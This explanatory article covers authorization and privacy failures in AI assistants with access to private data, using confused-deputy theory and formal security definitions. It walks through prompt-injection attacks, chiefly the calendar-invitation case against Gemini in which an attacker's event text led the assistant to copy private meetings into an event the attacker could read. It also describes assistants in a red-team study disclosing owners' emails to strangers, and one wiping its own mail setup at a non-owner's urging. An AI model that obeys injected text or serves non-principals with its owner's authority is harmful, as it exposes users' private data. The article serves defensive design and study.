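# How AI assistants with access to private data can bypass authorization and privacy controls, and how to design against it

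## How permissions work and where an AI assistant sits

An AI assistant with access to private data is a language model connected to tools and credentials that let it read a person's mail, calendar and files and act for that person. It can summarize an inbox, find a free hour for a meeting or post an update in a team's chat channel. The services that hold the data had access controls long before these assistants existed, and those controls still operate when an assistant connects. But sometimes private data reaches someone who should not have it even though every check passes.

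### Who may see Alice's calendar

Alice's colleagues need to know when she is free, but they should not know what she is doing. When her colleague Bob opens her calendar, he sees only that she is busy from three to four, while Alice sees that she has an appointment with a cardiologist.

Alice and Bob are both principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a principal as an entity whose authority a system can represent, constrain and audit. Programs and organizations can be principals too. When Bob signs in, authentication establishes that he is Bob. Authorization is the separate decision about whether he may perform a given action on a given resource. Bob is not authorized to read the details of Alice's three o'clock entry, even though he has been authenticated.

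The calendar service decides by checking an access list, which pairs each principal with what that principal may do. Google Calendar has five roles: no access, free/busy only, reader, writer and owner. Alice can assign a role to one person, a group, everyone in her company's domain or the public. She has given her company's domain the free/busy role. She can also change who sees the details of a single event. Marking it private limits them to people with writer access or higher, and marking it public shows them to everyone with at least the free/busy role, including Bob.

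Programs also need access, and for years people gave them their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this: the program had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the owner could revoke its access only by changing the password, which cut off every other program too. OAuth, now the common standard for delegating access, replaces the password with a token. The program asks Alice for access, and Alice approves the request with an authorization server that the calendar service trusts. That server then issues the program an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and lifetime. The program presents the token to the calendar service, which validates it and answers the request.

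A scope defines which operations the token allows. One Google Calendar scope covers only availability, another allows viewing and downloading every calendar the user can access, and the broadest also allows editing, sharing and permanently deleting them. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope their app needs.

A broad scope gives a program no rights that its user lacks. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, Alice tries to open a file through an application. The storage service checks whether someone has granted the application the file-reading scope for Alice and whether Alice herself may read the file, and it opens the file only if both are true. The program can therefore do only what both its scope and its user's own rights allow. If Bob can see only that Alice is busy at three, a program he authorizes to read every calendar he can access can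 see only that on her calendar too.

### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. Everything the model uses at a given step must fit in its context window: the operating company's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and any material the assistant has fetched. Retrieval searches documents or mail and copies relevant passages into that window. Tools are functions the model can request, such as listing calendar events or sending a message. South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, that many tools are wrappers around existing web interfaces, with a description added so that a model can find and use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely adopted standard for connecting models to such tools.

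The remaining part is the runtime, ordinary software that assembles the context window, carries out tool calls and holds the credentials. The model does not run a developer's tools. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model calls such a tool by producing structured output with the tool's name and a set of arguments. The developer's application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the result back to the model.

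Suppose Alice types "what is on my calendar today?"

1. The runtime places her question in the context window, together with the operator's instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model produces a call: the name of the calendar tool, with today's date as the argument.
3. The runtime attaches a credential and sends the request to the calendar service. The model need never receive the credential.
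4. The calendar service checks permission. It validates the credential, compares the requested operation with the scope, and looks up what the principal behind the credential may do with this calendar.
5. The service returns the events, and the runtime copies them into the context window.
6. The model composes an answer from everything in the window, and the runtime displays it.

The calendar service checks permissions once, at step 4. The request it checks contains a credential, an operation and some arguments, but normally not Alice's question or a list of the people who will read the answer. Once the events are in the context window, they are ordinary text, and the service has no control over how they are used. If a company has copied its documents into a search index for retrieval, a query can run without involving the original service, so the index has to apply each user's permissions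 itself.

Step 2 also works differently in older software. South describes a button click or a submitted form as a clear and auditable grant of intent. An assistant instead has to interpret loose instructions, which may arrive as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, so its call at step 2 may rest on a misreading of the request. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's choice to call a tool should never count as permission to call it. The model proposes a call, and other software has to authenticate the principals and decide whether to allow the call.

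### Three kinds of credential

The calendar service's decision at step 4 depends on the credential the runtime attached at step 3. Suppose Bob asks the office's shared scheduling assistant what Alice is doing at three. Under Alice's access list, the right answer is "she is busy".

The runtime may use a token delegated by Bob, who has signed in and approved the connection. The service then receives a request from a known program acting for Bob, applies his free/busy role, and returns a busy block. However, the service may not be able to tell the assistant from Bob. South reports that assistants' actions often cannot be distinguished from their users', which leaves gaps in accountability, and recommends that the program prove what its user delegated to it while remaining identifiable as a separate party.

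A service account, by contrast, is an identity that belongs to the program. OAuth provides for this with a grant type in which a client authenticates as itself. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* explains that, with no user in the transaction, the service checks only what an administrator has allowed the application to do. An application with the general permission to send mail can send it as any user in the organization. Even a permission with the same name grants different access in its delegated and application forms. Microsoft explains that an application with the delegated form of "Files.Read.All" can read only the files its user can read, while the application form allows it to read every file in the organization. If an administrator has given the scheduling assistant's account read access to all calendars, the service returns Alice's appointment in full. It does not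 apply Bob's free/busy role, because nothing in the request names Bob.

An assistant may also use its builder's credentials. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants, a builder can connect a tool with a personal login, which the assistant then uses for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that users might then retrieve information that only the builder's account may see. It leaves this option on by default, along with the option to require each user to sign in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* similarly warns that when a creator publishes an assistant with a personal connection, anyone who can use it may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator".

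Now suppose Alice is the builder. When Bob asks the assistant about three o'clock, the calendar service receives a valid request from Alice's account to read Alice's calendar, so it grants the request. The token may even be an ordinary, properly issued delegated token, but it was Alice who delegated the access, and the question came from Bob. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it is led to use its own authority for someone who isn't entitled to the result.

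| Credential | Principal in the request | Rights the service applies | What comes back for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's delegated token | Bob, through the assistant | Bob's, within the token's scope | "Busy" |
| Service account with access to all calendars | The assistant | The assistant's | The full entry |
| Alice's credentials, as builder | Alice, through the assistant | Alice's, within the token's scope | The full entry |

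In the lower two rows, only the runtime knows that Bob asked. Unless its developers apply Alice's access list a second time, nobody does.

Builders have practical reasons for accepting this. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), assistants in the chat service Slack generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. Scheduled work has a similar problem. Microsoft warns that if a Copilot Studio administrator forbids builders' credentials, assistants that run in the background fail because no live user is present. South adds that no popular protocol supports an assistant serving several people with different permissions in one conversation. Microsoft suggests using the builder's login for low-risk lookups such as a weather forecast, and each user's own login where data is restricted to particular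 people.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's advice on service accounts seems to conflict, mostly because these accounts differ in what they can reach. OpenAI recommends a service account over a personal one for any shared connection. Microsoft says application-only access is broader than delegated access in most cases and should never be used where users would normally sign in to manage their own resources. A service account that can open only one team calendar exposes far less than Alice's personal login, while one with organization-wide permission exposes far more. The service doesn't apply Bob's own rights in either case. The vendors' pages show how these products are designed to handle credentials, but contain no figures on how often anyone has seen data through the wrong account.

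### Whose authority, and where the information goes

If the assistant handles Bob's request with his own token, it acts with his authority, and the access list works as Alice intended. If it uses a service account or Alice's login instead, it acts with someone else's authority.

An assistant with the right credential can still send information to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose Alice asks her own assistant, under her own delegated token, to post a summary of her day in the team channel. She may read her calendar and post in the channel, so both services correctly allow the calls. But the summary mentions the cardiologist, and its audience (everyone who can see what the assistant writes) includes colleagues to whom Alice gave only free/busy access. Neither service compared that audience with the calendar's access list. This problem is older than AI. When Alice invites someone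 to a meeting, Google puts a copy of the event on that person's calendar, and that person's sharing settings then govern who sees the copy. An assistant also makes copies, but it does so constantly and in new wording.

Surapani and colleagues represent the two questions as separate graphs. Their delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to them. Alice's authority passes through the company that operates the assistant to the assistant and then to the tools, and in a well-built system each step passes on no more authority than it received. Their provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Here, text can flow from the calendar entry into the context window, then into the summary, and on to the channel. The calendar appears in both graphs, as something to protect in the first and as a source of text in the second. The researchers want each tool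 call judged against both graphs together. Current practice falls well short of this, since a service checking a request can often identify only who holds the credential. They offer their notation as a common vocabulary rather than a formal theory.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the US standards agency NIST, makes the same division. It lists linking assistants to particular users and tracking data flows as separate possible areas of work. It also includes an open question to industry about how to determine whether a user is authorized to see the combination when an assistant combines data from several sources. Checking each source separately, however strictly, does not answer that question.

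An attacker can also put instructions in content that an assistant reads, which the assistant then follows as if its user had given them. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the user's data, because the runtime makes the resulting calls with credentials it already holds. For example, a stranger could send Alice a meeting invitation that contains instructions. The calendar service properly returns the invitation to her assistant at step 5, under her own token, and the next call the model produces may be one the stranger wanted.

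## What privacy settings made for people take for granted

Researchers at Miggo, an application security company, used a meeting invitation in this way against Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can answer questions about a user's calendar and add events to it. They got Gemini to summarize the user's private meetings in a new calendar event, which the sender of the invitation could often read. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* (January 2026) describes this as a bypass of Google Calendar's privacy controls, although the calendar service applied its own rules correctly at every step.

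### From the invitation to the leak

Suppose the user is Alice, who now lets everyone at her company see the details of her events but has marked the cardiologist appointment private. According to Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar*, a colleague with this access can read the details of events with default visibility, but sees a private event only as "Busy".

The sender writes an invitation whose description contains instructions for an assistant. Alice's invitation setting determines whether the service adds it to her calendar. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options. "From everyone" adds every invitation automatically. "Only if the sender is known" automatically adds those from her contacts, her own organization and people she has dealt with before, though Google warns that this may reveal to senders that they aren't in her contacts.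 The third option adds an invitation only after she responds by email. A stranger's invitation is added automatically only under "From everyone", while a colleague's is also added under the known-sender option.

This check depends only on who sent the invitation, not on what it contains. Brown University made the known-sender option its default in March 2026. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, explains that scammers were placing events directly on people's calendars, with links to fake pages in the descriptions. The setting works well enough against spam, but it doesn't block instructions from a sender Alice knows.

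The invitation then sits on the calendar until Alice asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she is free that day. To answer, Gemini reads all the relevant events, including the sender's. Alice's permissions now apply, and because she owns the calendar, Gemini can read everything on it, including private entries. This is consistent with Google's stated policy. Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) reports that Google limits AI answers in its office products to content the user may already view, and enforces permissions for each individual. The sender has no part in Alice's request, so there is no reason to check what the sender may see.

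Miggo reports that Google had already deployed a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. Such a filter evaluates wording and doesn't check anyone's permissions. According to Miggo, the invitation passed because it asked for things a user might plausibly want, such as a summary of the day's meetings.

Gemini followed the instructions. It summarized the day's meetings, created a new event and put the summary in the event's description. The relevant permission was the user's right to add events to her own calendar, which she had. Miggo does not describe Gemini asking her for confirmation. The user saw only Gemini's reply that the time was free.

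When the sender opens Alice's calendar, the service runs the last check, which covers the sender's access level and each event's visibility. The sender is allowed to see event details and the new event is not private, so the service displays the summary. The cardiologist appointment on the same page still appears as "Busy".

Miggo says that the new event was visible to the sender in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some", and neither gives a count. According to Google's instructions for administrators, the default for sharing with colleagues can be no sharing, free/busy information only or all information. Under free/busy sharing, the sender would see only one more busy block. The administrator can also cap sharing with people outside the company at free/busy, and no user can exceed that cap. Through sharing settings alone, a complete stranger could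 read the summary only if the company allowed fuller sharing with outsiders and Alice had opened her calendar to that person or to the public. A colleague has a much easier route if the company shares all details by default, and a colleague's invitation also gets past the stricter invitation setting.

### What Google had changed, and what it changed next

Google already knew that calendar invitations could carry instructions to Gemini. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The researchers ran the experiments on their own accounts. In one demonstration, the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked Gemini. Gemini responded to the thanks by opening the phone's browser at a web address containing the titles of six meetings. Whoever ran the server could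 read the titles from its log.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain. Gemini had specialized agents, including one for the calendar, and a coordinating model that planned their work. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and each agent's context stayed private. However, the coordinator received each agent's output. The calendar agent included the invitation's text in its answer, and the coordinator acted on that text when the user sent the next message. The researchers also used this route to turn on a boiler, open windows and start a video call. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

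Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk by scoring the harm an attack could do and the effort it would take. They give no success rates over repeated trials, so their work shows that these attacks were possible on real products, but not how reliably they worked. Miggo says its attack needed no direct user interaction, although someone had to ask Gemini a question. Nassi and colleagues more carefully call theirs a "1/2-click" attack, because the user must ask about emails or meetings, which an average user does several times a day.

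They reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. In the response printed with their paper, Google lists several changes:

- broader use of confirmation requests for risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or devices
- better detection and removal of suspicious web addresses
- a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, with further defenses against instructions in content that a user provides

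Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to test these defenses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) adds that the company trained Gemini on adversarial examples and surrounds the prompt with reminders to stick to the user's task. It also says that "potentially risky operations", such as deleting a calendar event, may trigger a confirmation request.

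Miggo's attack seems to have come after most of this work. Its example is about meetings on Saturday, July 19, and July 19 fell on a Saturday in 2025. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack showed that Gemini could still be manipulated despite the changes Google made after the SafeBreach research.

This is partly because the two attacks moved the data out by different routes. In the 2025 demonstration, meeting titles were sent out in a web address, and removing suspicious addresses helps against that. In Miggo's attack, the summary never left Google Calendar, so there was no address to remove. Confirmation requests could have stopped it, but apparently none appeared when Gemini created the event. Creating an event looks less risky than deleting one if the concern is losing data, but it can be riskier for privacy because other people may be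 able to read the new event.

Nassi and colleagues had proposed that when an assistant uses several tools of the same agent in a single run, the user should confirm every tool call after the first, however risky or safe the operation looks. Under that rule, Gemini could have read Alice's calendar without her approval but would have needed it to create the event. They estimated that this measure and four others together would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. They based that estimate on the same scoring scheme, not on a test of the defenses.

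Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw, according to both Miggo and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Neither account explains what Google changed. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), by a member of Google's generative AI security team, is the company's fullest later statement. Gavish groups user confirmation with sanitizing URLs and limiting chains of tool calls. These are fixed rules under a central policy engine, so Google can respond to a new attack faster by editing a configuration than by retraining a model. Gavish does not link the rules to Miggo's report or say whether creating an event now needs confirmation. He writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and reports that training has lowered the success rate of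 attacks but gives no figures.

### Did the attack bypass the privacy controls?

Miggo calls the flaw an "Authorization Bypass", which usually means that an attacker avoided an access check or got it to give the wrong answer, but neither happened here. Alice is allowed to read her calendar and add events to it, and a colleague with access to event details is allowed to read events that are not private. If Alice had typed the same summary into the same event by hand, Google Calendar would have shown it to the same people.

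One failure was that the assistant used Alice's authority to create an event when she had only asked whether she was free. The sender was allowed to put an invitation on her calendar but not to direct her assistant. None of the access checks tested for that, because each one covered only Alice's rights over her calendar or, at the end, the sender's rights over the new event.

The other failure is that the private setting applies only to the event itself, while the information in it can be copied elsewhere. When Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new event, the new event's visibility setting determined who could see them. Programs can choose that setting, and Google's *Enum Visibility*, a reference page for people who write calendar scripts, includes a value that makes an event private. If Gemini's runtime had marked the new event private because its text came from private events,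 the colleague would have seen only another busy block. The calendar service was poorly placed to make that choice because it received a finished description with no record of where the text came from.

Miggo's wording is easier to defend when judged by the outcome. The sender in effect used Gemini to read private meetings and write to someone else's calendar, without permission to do either. Alice had marked her appointment private so that colleagues would not learn of it, and one learned of it anyway, even though the setting's rule was never broken.

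The calendar's access check worked correctly, so the flaw cannot be repaired there. Alice could have blocked this reader by restricting her colleagues to free/busy information, but that would also have hidden the details of all her ordinary meetings. It still would not have protected her against the 2025 attack, which sent meeting titles to an outside server and did not depend on calendar sharing.

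### Five assumptions about the reader

Google Calendar's sharing options make sense if people open calendars themselves and look at them on a screen. The options rest on at least five assumptions about those people. Google's help pages do not state them, but they can be inferred from the places where Gemini behaved differently from a person. Four of them clearly failed in the Miggo case.

A service that checks Alice's permission assumes that *the person it checked is the one who will read the data* and decide what to do with it. Calendars have long let people give helpers access, but a human secretary would appear on the access list for Alice's calendar under his own name. Gemini read the calendar under Alice's rights, and text from the sender partly determined what it did next. Alice herself saw the summary only if she later came across the new event.

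The settings also assume that *the reader can tell a message from an order*. Anyone who can send Alice an invitation can choose the text she reads in it, which is acceptable because she doesn't have to do what it says. If a description asked her to copy her private meetings into a new event, she would know that the request came from the sender and could refuse. People are sometimes fooled, as Brown's trouble with phishing shows, but they still have to carry out the request themselves and can become suspicious partway through. Gemini treated the sender's text as Alice's request because of how language models process their input. Without this mistake, it would have read the same private events and answered her question correctly without disclosing anything.

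Another assumption is that *what a person reads goes back to that person*, who then decides separately whether to pass it on. Google relied on this in its privacy guidance for Gemini in Workspace, where it assured customers worried about leaks outside their organization that no content is shared "unless a user in your organization explicitly does so". In Miggo's attack, the user shared nothing explicitly. She asked a question and got a short reply, while the data went into an event. This contradicted Google's assurance if the sender was an outsider. If a colleague sent it, the assurance remained true because nothing had left the organization, but it didn't help Alice. The assumption can also fail without an attacker. Alice decided to share a summary with the team channel, but the assistant chose its contents.

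Many people also take for granted that *searching takes effort*. Someone may have permission to open thousands of documents and still never see most of them, because finding and reading them would take too long. Miggo's case barely tests this assumption, because Alice's calendar for one day fits on a screen and she could have summarized it herself in a minute. The attack saved effort mainly for the sender, who had to write only one invitation. Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking more people only requires sending the same invitation to more addresses. The assumption matters far more for a company's shared files, where an assistant can quickly find a document that a colleague had permission to open but would never have come across.

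Finally, the settings rely on *the interface to limit what a reader can do with the data*. On Google Calendar's own pages, reading an event changes nothing. To move its details into another event, Alice would have to open the private entry, copy the text, create a new event, paste the text in and save it. The form for the new event also lets her set who can see it. Each step gives her a chance to notice what she is doing. Gemini had a tool for reading events and another for creating them, and it could use both while answering one question. The 2025 demonstrations went further, because the assistant that read the calendar could also control a phone and household devices, including windows, whereas a calendar page can display a stranger's invitation but can't operate those devices.

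## The confused deputy: serving one party with another's authority

When Gemini copied Alice's private meetings into a new event, it used her rights to do what the sender of an invitation wanted. Programs made this kind of error long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records at the request of a user who had no right to change them. The operating system followed its own rules throughout.

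### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy calls his story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions for the machine. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX.

1. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
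2. Hardy's team also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company kept its billing information in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
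5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the team granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

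The compiler had authority from its license, which was meant for statistics, and from the user's own rights, which were meant for debugging output. But it asked for files by name and couldn't specify which authority to use, so the license also covered the file the user chose. This is *ambient authority*, permission that applies to everything a program does without the program naming the permission or the person it is acting for. Hardy doesn't use the term, but *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) applies it to Hardy's compiler.

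The team added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then correctly fail. However, some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. The rules for opening a file were already hard to follow, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

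He concluded that the system should never have separated a file's name from the permission to use it. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only when writing statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. Someone without the right to write to BILL would have no such capability to hand over, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

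Hardy had a professional interest in this conclusion because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built its KeyKOS operating system on capabilities. His reasoning about the compiler holds regardless, but he gives no figures for his claim that capability systems were usually smaller than access-list systems and performed excellently.

An assistant with a service account is in much the same position as the compiler. When Bob asks about Alice's three o'clock entry, the assistant uses the service account's permissions, not Bob's, to read the calendar he named.

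Capabilities are harder to use well with a language model, though. The compiler's programmers knew which code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have used the right capability in each place. A model produces all its tool calls in the same way, from a context window that mixes text from many people. If Alice had given Gemini one capability to read her calendar and another to add events, those would have been enough for it to follow the sender's instructions. More generally, Gallo points out that a capability rules out the error in the single step it is handed over for, but the error can return if a program keeps the capability and uses it for an unrelated request.

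### Two definitions that disagree about the calendar

Hardy gives a diagnosis but no formal definition. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy with a set of permissions, R. The pair (Alice, Alice's calendar) is in R if Alice may access her calendar, and the assistant has pairs of its own. An assistant becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

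(user, resource) ∉ R, but (assistant, resource) ∈ R.

The user here is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it also does administrative work. If the assistant runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should use the employee's.

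Gallo works with privileges, which pair an operation with a resource, such as (write, BILL). A confused deputy exists if there is a user U, a deputy D and a privilege for which all of the following are true:

- U does not have the privilege.
- D has it.
- U sends D a request.
- D exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request.

Hardy's compiler and the salary query satisfy both definitions, but the definitions differ on whose permissions matter. Siu and colleagues consider only the permissions of the authenticated user who started the task, while in Gallo's definition, U can be any principal whose request leads to the action.

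In the calendar case, Alice started the task and held every right that Gemini used, so the case does not meet Siu and colleagues' definition. It does meet Gallo's if U is the sender of the invitation, who had no right to create an event in Alice's name. Gemini had that right through Alice and used it because of the sender's text. Reading the private entries is a less clear example, because Gemini had to look at the day's events to answer Alice anyway.

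Applying Gallo's definition this way means treating the invitation as a request to Gemini, although the sender addressed it to Alice and Gemini came across it while reading her calendar. This is a broad but reasonable reading of "request", since Gallo assumes that an attacker may influence the content a request carries as well as the request itself.

The choice of definition affects which fix looks sufficient. If the assistant has a permission that its user lacks, the developer can fix the problem by limiting the assistant to the user's rights. Gemini already had only Alice's rights, so this would have changed nothing. Siu and colleagues instead classify such a case as indirect prompt injection, in which text from an unauthenticated source causes an action that does not serve the user's objective.

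Gallo proposes tracking which request caused each step. Whoever makes a request selects some of their privileges for it, and each later step may use only privileges that the previous step had. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges at step i, the rule is Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no step can use a privilege missing from the initial set C₀. If Alice's question had started such a chain with read access alone, Gemini could not have created the event, no matter who suggested it. But the proof assumes that someone has already selected the initial privileges. A person or program would still have to work out that "am I free?" requires only read access, and a request such as "sort out my afternoon" would be much harder to translate into privileges.

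### Four security properties

Siu and colleagues consider an action secure only if four security properties hold, and they describe the confused deputy as one of several attacks that break at least one of them. Their running example is a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

- *Task alignment* requires the user's objective to be a permitted one and the run as a whole to stay with it. The assistant violates this if it starts shopping for a skillet because the recipe recommends one.
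- *Action alignment* requires each action to serve the objective. Recording conversation through the device's microphone might turn up useful ingredients, but a request for recipes does not authorize it.
- *Source authorization* requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source. There is an exception for outside text that serves the user's objective, such as the oven temperature in a recipe the user asked the assistant to follow.
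- *Data isolation* requires information to flow only where permissions allow. The assistant violates this if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

In the calendar case, action alignment failed because creating the event did not help answer Alice's question. Source authorization also failed, because the instruction came from the sender and the exception did not apply. Moving text from one event on Alice's calendar to another violates data isolation if the permission graph includes the colleagues who can read the new event, but looks harmless if the graph contains only Alice and her calendar.

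The paper's formula does not always match its explanations. Siu and colleagues describe the salary query as a failure of source authorization, but the formula for that property only checks whether the source is authenticated, and the employee is authenticated. The query instead violates data isolation, because the employee's request flows to a database that the employee may not access. In another example, a recipe website tells the assistant which of the user's payment methods to choose. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though paying serves the purchase, but their combined formula would allow it because of the exception for outside text.

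Checking the properties also requires knowing which text caused an action, where that text came from and whether the action serves the objective. Current systems do not have this information. Siu and colleagues use the term "oracles" for functions that would provide it, and they acknowledge that practical defenses can only approximate them.

### Borrowed logins and strangers' orders

A service account shared by all users creates the simplest kind of confused deputy. Bob's question about Alice's calendar meets both definitions, even if nobody intends harm. Bob may not know that he shouldn't see what he is asking for.

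An assistant that runs on its builder's credentials fits the definitions less neatly. It may have no permissions of its own, so Siu and colleagues' second condition holds only if the builder's rights count as the assistant's. Gallo explicitly counts delegated tokens as authority a program may hold. In practice the result for Bob is the same, but the builder's rights can change without anyone editing the assistant. Suppose Alice publishes an assistant that searches the files she can open, none of which contain anything sensitive at the time. Six months later she joins a hiring committee and gains access to candidates' files. Anyone who uses her assistant may now be able to search those files too. Hardy's compiler also became unsafe when someone granted it a license, without any change to its code.

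Even an assistant with a single owner can serve the wrong person if other people can talk to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six assistants built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four assistants used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The assistants could use their tools without restriction, run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

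People who did not own the assistants got them to run commands, transfer files and disclose email. The assistants carried out most requests that did not look harmful, even when the request had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. In one exchange, a researcher told an assistant called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

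The team also planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of the fictional owner of another assistant, Jarvis. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked for the Social Security number directly, but when the researcher asked for the full emails, Jarvis provided them with the number still in them. The refusal depended on how the request looked, even though the researcher had no right to anything in the mailbox. An ordinary check of the researcher's permissions would have blocked both requests.

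One assistant became suspicious when a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address. Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner, and the researcher later pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local mail setup after the researcher approved the step. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still on the provider's server.

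Gallo's definition fits the disclosures well, because the researchers sent their requests directly to the assistants and did not need to hide instructions in a document. Discord displayed a name for each speaker, but Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. The tools also did not restrict what an assistant could do based on who was asking.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures were possible, which takes only one example, and they did not estimate how often the failures happen. They tested early software with very broad permissions, and some attacks failed. For instance, one assistant refused to help with email spoofing. A company that limits its assistant's tools and lets only employees talk to it would face fewer of these problems, although an employee could still ask for a colleague's mail.

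Limiting an AI agent to its user's rights does not prevent misuse if the system misidentifies the user. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support, had a vulnerability of this kind, called BodySnatcher. The security company AppOmni disclosed in January 2026 that an outsider could pose as any user of a vulnerable system by supplying that person's email address. The software behind ServiceNow's chat assistant relied on a secret that was the same for every customer, and it accepted the email address as proof of identity. By posing as an administrator, the outsider could direct an AI agent to create a new account with full privileges.

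### The Instagram takeovers

People who need account recovery cannot sign in, so their identity is uncertain. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a wider release of an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and change settings on Facebook, and would later be able to do the same on Instagram. The company had also started using it to help people who could not log in to either service, at first in select cases in the United States and Canada.

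The Instagram recovery tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, let a person ask for a password reset link by email. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have rejected a request if the email address supplied did not match the one associated with the account. A bug prevented this check from working properly, so the system sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message.

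The takeovers began around April 17, 2026, and Meta discovered them on May 31. A filing with Maine's attorney general gave the total as 20,225 accounts, as this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* first reported. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta considers this an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

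Attackers used the Obama White House's account, dormant since 2017, to post political messages. They also took over accounts belonging to a senior Space Force official and the home security company SimpliSafe. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached. The larger figure may include accounts where someone obtained a link but two-factor authentication prevented the login, though the article does not explain the difference. More than 3,500 accounts had their user names changed. The attackers could have read direct messages, contact details and birth dates, but Meta says it does not know what they viewed.

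Early reports differ from Meta's letter on two points. Engadget reported that two-factor authentication did not protect accounts. Meta's letter contradicts this, as did the attackers, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Krebs also describes a video in which the assistant appears to link a new email address to an account before sending a code there, whereas Meta describes only a reset link sent to the wrong address. Adding an address is a greater power than sending a link because it changes who can control the account.

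Meta blames the missing check, not the AI. It wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed, but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". The known facts largely support this explanation of the immediate cause. The attackers asked for something the tool existed to provide and supplied the wrong address, without needing to hide instructions or persuade the model to break a rule. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links.

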